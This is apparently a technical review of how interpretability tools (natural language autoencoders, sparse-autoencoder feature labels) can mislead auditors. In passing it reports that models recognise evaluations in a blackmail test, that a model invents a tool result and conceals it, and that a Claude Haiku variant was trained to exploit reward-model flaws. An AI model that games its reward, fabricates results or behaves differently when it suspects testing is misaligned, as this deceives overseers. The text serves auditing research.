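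The rule can also miss a target's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation, where the target has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the target openly wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the rule flagged. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and the remark about testing takes up only a few of them. If a concept is present at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 will include it only 39% of the time. Sampling does not explain all the misses, though, because even descriptions of tokens next to the remark did not mention a test.

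Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that the measure is not calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean the target believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate without a change in the target. They recommend comparing rates between conditions, but even these comparisons can mislead if response lengths or false-positive rates differ.

### Choosing which tokens to explain

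Random tokens are a poor choice if only a few have relevant descriptions. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four datasets. OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust contain prompt injections, instructions meant to divert a model from its task. Liars' Bench contains honest and dishonest answers, and the fourth dataset comes from secret-word models. A language model judged whether each description was about the threat an auditor would be looking for.

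The researchers then tested ways to choose tokens before generating any descriptions. They computed 13 measures from the target, such as its uncertainty about the next token. They also trained a simple statistical model to rank tokens using only their position and the part of the chat they came from, such as the user's message or the reply. This ranking beat the best single measure in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and target.

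The table shows how well an auditor would do by explaining 5% of the tokens, as a share of the success rate from explaining all of them:

| Dataset | One relevant description, random tokens | One relevant description, tokens chosen by chat structure | Three relevant descriptions, tokens chosen by chat structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Secret-word models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
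| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Liars' Bench, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, the ranking by chat structure reached 81.3% when only one relevant description was required. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on repetition, but requiring three relevant descriptions makes the audit noticeably harder on two of the datasets in the table. The ranking may also do worse elsewhere, because the researchers trained it on labelled transcripts in which the threat was always in the same part of the chat.

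A relevant description can still be false, and repeated descriptions can mislead, as they do in the Tensor Trust dataset. Between 68% and 86% of its descriptions were judged relevant, but the rate was lower inside the attack than outside it. The prompts tell the target to protect an access code, and the judge also counted descriptions of the target doing so as relevant. An auditor looking for repeated references to the threat would therefore find them whether or not there had been an attack.

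The secret-word models provide a better check because Torrielli and colleagues could compare descriptions of the same text across models that hid different words. At those tokens, they found the model's own secret word in 12% to 25% of descriptions and another model's word in at most 2.8%. The difference must come from the activations. However, the test covered only "moon", "ship" and "snow", so it does not rule out a high false-positive rate for words such as "book".

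Selecting tokens with a ranking can also change the false-positive rate. A ranking trained to find descriptions that mention a threat may favour tokens at which the decoder mentions threats too readily. A noise floor measured at random tokens would then be too low, so an auditor should use the same ranking to select tokens from the control transcripts.

### Combining activations before decoding

The methods so far decode each activation separately and then pool the texts. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead gave the decoder several activations at once, using Qwen3-8B as the target. One version received activations from 28 layers at a single token. Another also received a learned weighted average of the activations at all earlier tokens.

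The 28-layer version was better at finding six secret words that the ordinary NLA had recovered more reliably from early layers. Adding the earlier tokens helped the decoder reveal when a book was written but made little difference on the other tests.

Bazzani and Mossing's final version also made substantially fewer false claims about the text. This improvement came from a short final stage of training, not from the wider input. In that stage, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the descriptions with the text and with several sampled continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. Claims about the target's internal state did not affect the reward if Opus could not check them, so the improvement may not extend to claims about reasoning.

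When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary decoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The decoder trained with the reward throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, without naming one. Vague claims are easier to get right and to repeat, so accuracy and recurrence can both rise while the descriptions become less informative.

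A wider input can also encourage text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing trained another version of the NLA on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. These quotations may be accurate, but they add little for an auditor, who can already read the text.

A cheaper method is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and decode only the result. For a window of w tokens with activations h₁ to h_w, the average is

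h̄ = (1/w) · (h₁/‖h₁‖ + … + h_w/‖h_w‖)

This average preserves the full strength of a concept that is equally strong at every token, but reduces a concept present at only one token to 1/w of its strength. The results followed this pattern. Descriptions mentioned secret words mostly at the start of the reply, so wider windows made the words harder to recover. In another test, the target invented a result after a tool failed and did not disclose this. Wider windows made the invention easier to detect until they extended beyond the invented passage.

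Pooling texts after decoding has different drawbacks. A rule that counts a concept if any description mentions it can detect a concept present at only one token, but false positives accumulate, and the decoder has to run w times. The separate descriptions also preserve order and disagreement, so they can show, for example, where a conversation switches from Russian to Spanish. A single description of the averaged activation might mention either language, both or neither.

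Averaging activations first does not remove shared bias either. The differences between tokens partly cancel, but the decoder can still misread the average. A decoder trained only on single activations might even misread averages more often, since no single token produced them. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained one version with averages of 4 to 256 tokens in a quarter of its examples, which improved the recovery of secret words from wide windows.

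Bazzani and Mossing combined the two methods to detect invented results. They averaged the activations in each window, then sampled 48 descriptions of the average. They measured the share of descriptions that indicated an invention and found a false-positive rate of about 1% on transcripts without one. If they had flagged a window whenever any of its 48 descriptions indicated an invention, independent errors at that rate would have produced false alarms in 38% of the windows from those transcripts.

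## False claims inherited from the decoder's training text

Pooling explanations from more tokens or samples does not change the decoder, so it does not correct anything false the decoder learned in training. An NLA decoder first learns to write descriptions by imitating another model's guesses about what the target is thinking. If those guesses are biased, the decoder can repeat the bias for every text, token and sample.

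Suppose the guessing model often describes requests about weapons as tests of the assistant. The decoder then learns to mention tests whenever an activation comes from such a request, whether or not the target represents it as a test. An auditor who reads fifty descriptions of the same conversation may find the claim in most of them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt is leading, but they wanted the first-stage texts to resemble the descriptions that the decoder would later write. To limit the bias, they used mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, so that there was no assistant whose thoughts Claude Opus 4.5 could speculate about. They add that they did not study this carefully. Some early runs without the first stage ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose, so dropping it was not a good alternative.

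### Retraining an NLA on altered guesses

In 2026, researchers tested how much the Claude-written guesses matter by retraining an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the guesses between runs. They used the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released, but with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

In the first experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every guess. The decoder learned to end its descriptions with it, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same for every activation does not help the reconstructor, so the decoder earns more reward by using those tokens for something that varies.

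They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. One guess compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. When training ended at 780 steps, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, and neither praised the city. The metaphors had some connection to the text but were a long-winded way to describe it.

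For the third experiment, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. But it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even though the instruction was to make everything false.

These guesses initially made the reconstructor's task much harder. After the first stage, it explained 33% of the variance in the activations from the false guesses, compared with 61% from ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap, but the descriptions remained false:

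| Guesses used in the first stage | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Related but false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible here if it is true of the text. The decoder trained on false guesses ended with 99.3% implausible claims, yet it scored almost the same as the normal decoder. Reinforcement learning made this decoder's claims slightly more plausible and the normal decoder's claims much less plausible.

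To measure plausibility, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each from 0 to 1. Denamganaï, who reviews these results, notes that they don't establish whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. This matters most for the smallest figures, since most of the final 0.7% could be mistakes if Opus wrongly accepted one false claim in 200. But a mostly truthful decoder would score that low only if Opus rejected nearly all of its true claims.

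The experiments also cover only one small, fairly old model, and larger models may behave differently. Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning affects false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training for their Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B.

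The Carthage results suggest that training removes a slant that takes up space without conveying anything about the activation, but a slant that varies with the input could survive. If the guesses mention tests whenever a text contains a dangerous request, the word "test" helps the reconstructor by indicating such a request, even if the target model does not represent the text as a test. This kind of slant is the most likely to mislead an auditor, and the researchers did not try it.

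### Why the reconstruction score misses false claims

A high score is compatible with descriptions that are systematically false. Let D(h) be the description that the decoder writes for activation h, and R(d) the activation that the reconstructor builds from description d. Let s be a rule that swaps the words "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur. Now suppose that the decoder applies this swap to everything it writes, and the reconstructor applies it to everything it reads. Two swaps cancel out, so

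R(s(s(D(h)))) = R(D(h))

If the decoder described every dog as a cat but the rebuilt activations stayed the same, the score would not change. A penalty keeps the decoder's wording close to its first-stage wording, which discourages this swap if the first-stage texts were accurate. If those texts already called dogs cats, the penalty helps preserve the error.

Dingeto found that this can happen without deliberately false guesses. In an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, jointly trained decoders and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Denamganaï found little sign of a private code in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When an outside model reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to an activation rebuilt from another conversation's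 description. If the reconstruction had relied on a code based on word choice, the rewording should have moved it further.

The score can also miss false claims when the decoder uses words in their normal sense, because a single claim barely affects the score. In Denamganaï's comparisons, the original description always scored higher than one from another conversation, but it scored higher than a version with one false claim only about 60% of the time.

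In one of these versions, a single word changed from "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï measured how such edits affect the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, which is about 22 degrees to begin with:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the angle |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light rewording that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees |

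A researcher who chose descriptions by score would tend to prefer a false claim in the original wording to a true one in new words. Changing one token barely increased the error. It moved the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error of 22 degrees, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees.

The result is still slightly better than chance. When Denamganaï replaced words at random, without necessarily making a claim false, the original scored better with the reconstructor only 48% to 51% of the time. The rebuilt activations may also contain more information about truth than the angle measures. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output detected superficial edits much better than the angle did, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on false claims.

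Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result by deleting claims instead of falsifying them. They removed one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing a true claim worsened it more than removing a false one. The differences were noisy for individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

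The two findings are compatible because deletion and falsification remove different amounts of information. Deleting "the user asks about trademark law" removes the legal subject, while changing "trademark" to "copyright" keeps most of it. Deletion measures how useful a claim is to the reconstructor, and false claims can be useful too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing false claims hurt reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text. For example, the reconstructor can still infer that a text is about Korean history from a title that never appeared in it.

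True claims may also seem important partly because of where they appear in the description. In earlier work cited by the Carthage researchers, removing the last passage, about the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two passages barely affected it. If claims about the final token are also more often true, deleting true claims will do more damage on average for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare true and false claims from the same passage, but it still would not reveal a bias that the reconstructor had learned to use.

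### Rewarding accurate descriptions

If the score does not favour the truth, researchers can add a reward that does. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a decoder with a method called AVPO. In the first stage, which uses no guesses, the decoder learns to reproduce a text of at most 64 tokens from the activation of its last token. Later, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, answers questions using only the decoder's output.

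For the second stage, the decoder writes eight versions of each text, and each version receives three scores between 0 and 1. The first two measure whether Qwen3-32B can answer a question about the gist and a question about a detail from that version. The third compares the names and numbers in the version with those in the original:

names-and-numbers score = 2 × (number of shared items) / (items in the original + items in the version)

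If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the version contains "Alice" and "London", the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.4. The decoder loses credit for omitting "Paris" and "2024" and for inventing "London". This score makes up 30% of the reward and is the only part that explicitly penalizes invented details. The researchers then pair the best version with the worst and train the decoder to make the best one more likely relative to the worst.

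With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, this raised the average score for gist and detail on Llama-3.1-8B activations from 0.389 to 0.624. The best competing method scored 0.492. Training only on the better versions helped very little, so the decoder had to learn from the contrast. But after four rounds, 37% of the outputs repeated at least half of their four-token sequences, up from 1.5%.

The names-and-numbers score did not improve in a smaller experiment with the same reward. It was 0.232 before preference training and 0.228 after one round. Without the explicit penalty, it fell to 0.211, so the penalty prevented most of the drop.

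A test on 250 summaries of medical cases shows a similar pattern. The competing decoders answered questions directly from the activation, while AVPO's output went to Qwen3-32B:

| Measure | Three competing decoders | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after four rounds | Answering without any text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name invented | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Patient's name correct | 1–9% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
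| Age correct within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Sex correct | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Score for main complaint | 46–52% | 38% | 51% | 11% |

Zhao and colleagues stress that AVPO invents names far less often than competing methods. It already had this advantage before preference training, which slightly increased its rate of invented names. The design probably explains much of the advantage, because a decoder that is asked for a patient's name tends to supply one, while a decoder that only reproduces text can leave the name out. The summaries describe only ten fictitious patients, 25 summaries each, so the errors are unlikely to be independent.

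AVPO avoids another model's guesses by training on the original text, but this limits what it can report. Its reward favours recovering that text, which an auditor already has. The reward does not measure whether the target suspects a test or plans to deceive.

### Whether the judge adds its own bias

In the main experiments, Qwen3-32B answers the questions, scores the answers used in the reward, and measures the final performance. If it accepts a certain kind of error, preference training can teach the decoder to make that error more often, and Qwen3-32B will score the change as an improvement in the final evaluation. Every sample from the decoder would then share that error.

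To check their judge, Qwen3-32B, Zhao and colleagues had several models score the same 2,000 answers. Its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with those of both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. The judge's scores are therefore unlikely to be idiosyncratic, but all three models could share the same errors. Training poses a more difficult problem because it favors outputs that the judge scores highly. A judge can agree with other models on ordinary answers and still overrate the unusual ones that a decoder learns to produce.

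The medical test provides some evidence independent of Qwen3-32B, because GPT-4.1-mini scored the complaints and fixed rules checked names, age and sex. The score for complaints rose after preference training, so the gains do not depend entirely on Qwen3-32B as judge. However, the decoder became worse at age and sex and more likely to invent names, according to the fixed rules. A biased judge could cause this pattern, but the researchers attribute it to a reward that seldom involves a patient's age or sex.

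Qwen3-32B still answered the questions in this test, and a related model, Qwen3-14B, had written the training questions. The Qwen3-4B decoder scored lower than the Llama decoder before preference training (0.389 against 0.458) and slightly higher after it (0.624 against 0.608). The Qwen decoder may have learned to write text that a related model reads well. Repeating the evaluation with question writers, readers and judges from other model families would test this.

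To avoid vague descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing used a judge's reward only for the last 50 training steps, after 500 without it. A short final stage also gives a decoder less time to learn which errors the judge misses. Denamganaï suggests adding a direct comparison to NLA training, in which true descriptions must score higher than closely matched false ones. This requires knowing which descriptions are true, and nobody has a reliable way to determine that for claims about the target's reasoning.

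### Retraining from different starting texts

Researchers can look for inherited claims without knowing which claims are true. They train several decoders for the same target, each on different first-stage texts, and compare what the decoders write about the same activations. A claim that appears with only one set of texts probably comes from that set, while one that appears with every set must have another source, possibly the activation.

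The benefit is easy to calculate for numerical scores, such as how strongly an activation encodes a concept. Suppose that each score contains an error a common to all decoders, an error from the starting texts with variance τ², and sampling noise with variance σ². With K decoders and m samples from each, the expected squared error of the average is

a² + τ²/K + σ²/(Km)

If τ is 10 points and σ is 20, twenty descriptions from one decoder have an expected squared error of a² + 100 + 20. Four descriptions from each of five decoders have an expected squared error of a² + 20 + 20, so the part other than a² is only a third as large for the same number of descriptions. This assumes that the decoders' starting texts have unrelated slants. Five sets of guesses that one model wrote from the same instructions would probably share most of their slants.

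The starting texts can differ much more than that. The researchers behind the Carthage experiments also trained one decoder using only the last paragraph of each guess, and another to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. Both reached a reconstruction score of 0.67, though the researchers call the second a quick experiment and have limited confidence in it. Alternative starting texts therefore need not reduce reconstruction quality much, but training each decoder takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for reinforcement learning alone.

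Researchers could check for a specific slant by removing one subject from the starting texts. For example, an auditor worried about inherited references to testing could delete every such reference, retrain the NLA, and apply it to the same transcripts. Any references that returned during reinforcement learning could not have come from the starting texts. If none returned, the result would be ambiguous, because the penalty on new wording might also suppress a true claim.

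Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a result resembling the first outcome. They trained an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. The NLA's training data contained none of these documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the study, and references to the flaws generally became more frequent during training. The starting texts cannot explain this, but the decoder began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so the information about the study could have come from the decoder's weights instead of the activations.

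The same ambiguity appears in two descriptions from the experiment with false guesses. The passage recommended doing a manual outer-thigh exercise after a set on a squat machine. The normal decoder described marketing for rehabilitation equipment, and the one trained on false guesses described a book about rehabilitation exercises. The type of document changed with the starting texts, but both decoders mentioned rehabilitation, the upper body and exercise at home, none of which appeared in the passage. The target may have associated these ideas with the passage, or both decoders may have supplied them, since each began as a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on Claude's writing about the same documents.

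## Several language models labelling a feature from the same examples

With sparse-autoencoder features, replacing the explainer, the language model that writes the label, is much easier than retraining a decoder. But explainers work from text snippets on which the feature was active, so three explainers given the same snippets share nearly all their evidence. If the snippets have something striking in common, all three will probably name it, even if it doesn't describe the feature as a whole.

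In an invented example, a feature is active on 1,000 snippets. In 940 of them, someone gives something up, such as a job or a seat on a train, and the feature activates with a strength of 1. In the other 60, a chess player sacrifices a piece, and the strength is 10. A researcher shows the 20 strongest snippets to three language models. All 20 are about chess, so all three models write "sacrificing a piece in chess". They agree, but the right label is "giving something up".

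The researcher then tests both labels. Another language model reads a label and predicts which of 20 new snippets activate the feature. Ten do, and the other ten fit neither label. If the model makes no mistakes in applying the labels, its average accuracy depends on how the researcher picks the ten active snippets:

| Choice of active snippets | "Sacrificing a piece in chess" | "Giving something up" |
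|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 100% | 100% |
| In proportion to strength | 69% | 100% |
| At random | 53% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The narrow label is therefore almost useless for ordinary snippets, but a test on the strongest snippets can't distinguish it from the right label.

Real features can behave similarly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another feature activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A broader label would suit the weapons feature, but one is harder to find for the shuttle feature, whose weak activations may be partly noise.

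### Meanings that change with the dataset

Researchers encountered this problem before they automated labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model from Google. They found the ten sentences in each of four datasets that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings were unrelated.

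In this study, two human annotators labelled each set of ten sentences without knowing how the set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which combines all the neurons with random weights.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
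| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed most about the sentences with the strongest activations, and they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. Their agreement therefore showed that the sentences were similar, but not that the neuron represented a concept. The study covers only 25 neurons, and the table shows whether annotators saw a pattern, not whether they saw the same one.

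Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to be neighbours. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between datasets. Some meanings were more stable across datasets. In a single dataset, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

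### Testing labels by prediction and by intervention

In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated both the labelling of neurons and the testing of those labels. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its label, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 had labels that scored at least 0.8, though the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The researchers said a label scoring 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", but warned that even high-scoring labels could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

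In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring labels. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the label. On average, 64% of the fitting phrases activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating phrases fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in the test sentences, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

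High scores were possible despite these errors because each score came from only ten texts, five on which the neuron was strongest and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label fails only if a text containing "2001" is among the random ones. If a share q of all texts contain it, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

which is about 0.5% when q is 0.1%. The label would then get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, although half of what it predicts is wrong. Among the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy in the new test. All of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, and so narrow a range weakens any correlation, but the score was no help in choosing among the best labels.

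A label can also predict when a neuron is active without showing that the model uses the neuron. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 tasks that depend on the labelled concept. In their example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with its value for the year 2000. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001.

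The researchers ranked neurons by how their labels scored for a concept, then replaced the activations of the top few percent, followed by larger shares. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as replacing randomly chosen neurons. Replacing the neurons whose measured activations best matched the concept had a much larger effect, so suitable neurons existed but the labels did not identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect, so part of the problem may be that GPT-2 spreads concepts over many neurons.

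Since then, most of this work has moved from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features, and some researchers have changed how they choose examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) retested its labels on random fragments only. The scores were significantly lower than on a mixture of the strongest and random fragments, although the features still did better than the alternatives. Paulo and colleagues adopted tests of whether a feature is active, which let them include many examples of weak or no activation with little compute.

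Recent work still gives the strongest examples a special role. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini writes labels from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. The test uses ten texts on which the neuron is inactive and ten on which it is active, sampled in proportion to activation strength, as in the middle row of the chess table. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the model judging a feature's quality to treat the most active part of each example as "the primary evidence".

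### Consensus among three explainers

DECODE, the system that Kim and colleagues built to find faulty labels, relies partly on agreement between explainers. They applied it to all 16,384 features of one sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they drew 20 snippets, five from each quarter of its activation strengths, so the strongest examples did not dominate. Llama 3.1 70B wrote its labels from these snippets, but the labels by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature data, and were based on different inputs. The different inputs make the three labels more independent, but when the labels disagree, a researcher can't tell whether the explainers or their inputs caused the disagreement.

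To compute the consensus, the software gives each explainer a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If the k-th group of similar phrases comes from Eₖ explainers and has a total weight of Wₖ, then

consensus = (1/3) · Σₖ Wₖ(Eₖ − 1)/2

Suppose Llama writes "mathematical terms" and "exam questions", GPT-4o mini writes "mathematics vocabulary", and Gemini writes "words from mathematics" and "school tests". The mathematics group has a weight of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 and counts in full. The exam group has a weight of 1 and counts half, because only two explainers contributed to it. The consensus is (2 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. The formula does not use the snippets, so three identical wrong labels would score 1.

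Kim and colleagues therefore add three scores for each label, or nine per feature. For the detection score, Llama predicts which snippets activate the feature. For the fuzz score, it judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the right ones. The embedding score uses a separate model to measure how close the label's meaning is to snippets that activate the feature and to those that don't.

Llama thus tests its own labels as well as the others. Kim and colleagues argue that Llama has less room for favouritism in a classification task than in an open-ended judgement of quality. This is a good argument because the feature's real activations determine which predictions are right, while the consensus has no such external check. But the silent snippets are chosen at random, so an overly broad label can pass for the same reason as "2000 and 2001".

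Kim and colleagues do not report how closely the consensus follows the nine scores, so we cannot tell from their results whether agreement predicts accuracy. The results do show that automatic scores can miss bad features. Three interpretability researchers used DECODE for about two hours each. They sorted features by hand into five categories, and a classifier used their decisions to sort the rest. For comparison, an automatic rule with fixed thresholds also sorted the features.

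One category was for noisy features, which are active on snippets with no common pattern. The automatic rule recognised only 10% of these and classified 58% as well explained. The three experts, with their classifiers, recognised 67% to 87%. The correct answers are labels that one of the paper's authors gave to 233 features after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, so these labels are not an independent ground truth.

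According to the experts' results, 45% to 51% of all features were well explained, 43% to 46% were noisy, and only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explainers missed. Better explainers would therefore fix few of the failures. These shares are rough because the classifiers' labels were much less accurate than the experts' own.

Combining the experts raised the average F1 score across categories from about 0.4 to 0.62, but little of this gain came from voting. Most came from replacing one expert's automatic labels with labels that another had assigned by hand, which corrected 158 more labels than it made wrong. Majority voting corrected nine more than it made wrong, though it had fewer opportunities, since only 33 features had manual labels from more than one expert.

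An explainer that examines one feature at a time cannot detect some failures. Feature 13143 responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 responded to "state". Both features had faithful labels, but it became clear only after an expert compared them that the first covered the prefix with one arbitrary exception, the word "state".

The consensus can also influence the person who checks it. One expert read the consensus phrases before the snippets. For a feature with the phrase "missing", the expert found few matches and rejected the labels, then noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and accepted them. The expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend examining the snippets first. But "citation omitted" does fit "missing", so at least that reversal may have been right.

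### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Even an accurate label may describe something the target model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original models and of versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

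In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. In another control, the researchers kept the trained model but replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise every time, so no word had a consistent representation. Labels in that control scored close to chance, so a lenient test alone does not explain the similar scores.

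Labels can score well even on a random model, because it still represents the same word in a consistent way. A feature can respond to a word such as "small" or "tasks", and a label that mentions the word then predicts the feature's activations well. This makes the random model a useful null model, a comparison case that lacks the property of interest, here learned concepts. If its labels score as well as the trained model's, a high score can't show that the trained model has learned a concept.

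The labels sometimes claimed more than the snippets supported. One feature of a random model activated most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's label described nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", although the snippets shared only that string of letters.

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that did separate the models. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, across its strongest examples. The entropy is

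H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Entropy is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of trained models, as expected if features there were more abstract, but stayed lower in random models. Only the trained model had features that both responded to many different tokens and had labels that predicted them well. The researchers therefore conclude that average label scores do not prove that sparse autoencoders find anything real, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real.

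They used one explainer, so they did not measure agreement between explainers. Explainers should easily agree on features that respond to a single word, so a random model might also produce a high consensus. Computing DECODE's consensus for such a model would provide a baseline. If the random model's consensus averaged 0.8, a score of 0.8 for a trained model would be little evidence of what that model had learned.

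### Varying the evidence as well as the explainer

Suppose a label implies a prediction, from 0 to 100, of how likely a feature is to be active on a new snippet. The prediction's error has three unrelated parts with mean zero. The choice of examples contributes a variance of α², the explainer's habits β², and sampling noise σ². If M explainers share one set of examples, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

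α² + (β² + σ²)/M

If each explainer gets its own set, it is

(α² + β² + σ²)/M

With α = 10, β = 5, σ = 5 and three explainers, giving each explainer its own sample of examples reduces the error from 117 to 50 without any additional labels. When the explainers share examples, their three labels have an effective sample size of only 1.3.

Giving each explainer a different set of examples works only if the sets do not share a bias. In the chess example, if the researcher drew every set from the 50 strongest snippets, all three explainers would still write about chess. The sets must also include snippets of ordinary strength. But Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the whole range can become too broad to be meaningful. To avoid this, a researcher can label strong and ordinary examples separately. If the two labels match, the strongest examples have not distorted the result. If they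 differ, as they might for nuclear weapons and international conflict, the researcher can report both.

The test should include near misses, silent snippets that resemble the active ones. Suppose an explainer labels the chess feature "giving up or losing something", but the feature is silent when people lose things. If 1% of silent snippets describe a loss, a random sample of ten will include one only about 10% of the time, so the label will usually get a perfect score. If the researcher instead chooses five of the ten silent snippets to be about losses, the label's predictions for all five will be wrong and its accuracy will fall to 75%.

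Testing a label on other datasets guards against the error with neuron 221, which seemed to have a different meaning in each source of text. Using a model from another family to make the predictions also helps. If Llama labels snippets about Stark "authority" and also interprets that word loosely enough to match it to those snippets, the label may score well when Llama makes the predictions but poorly when other models do.

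Explainers usually also work from the same sparse autoencoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* retrained autoencoders from different random starting points and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no close match in another run. Explainers could agree perfectly on labels for such features even though the next run would not contain them. The problem depends on the model, since about 92% of the top 50 features in Gemma-2-9B did recur.

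For some features, input snippets are the wrong kind of evidence. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates on snippets with no simple common pattern. When they increased its activation, the model wrote words associated with reputation. An explainer that received the changed output could easily have seen this, but more explainers that received only the snippets would not have found it.

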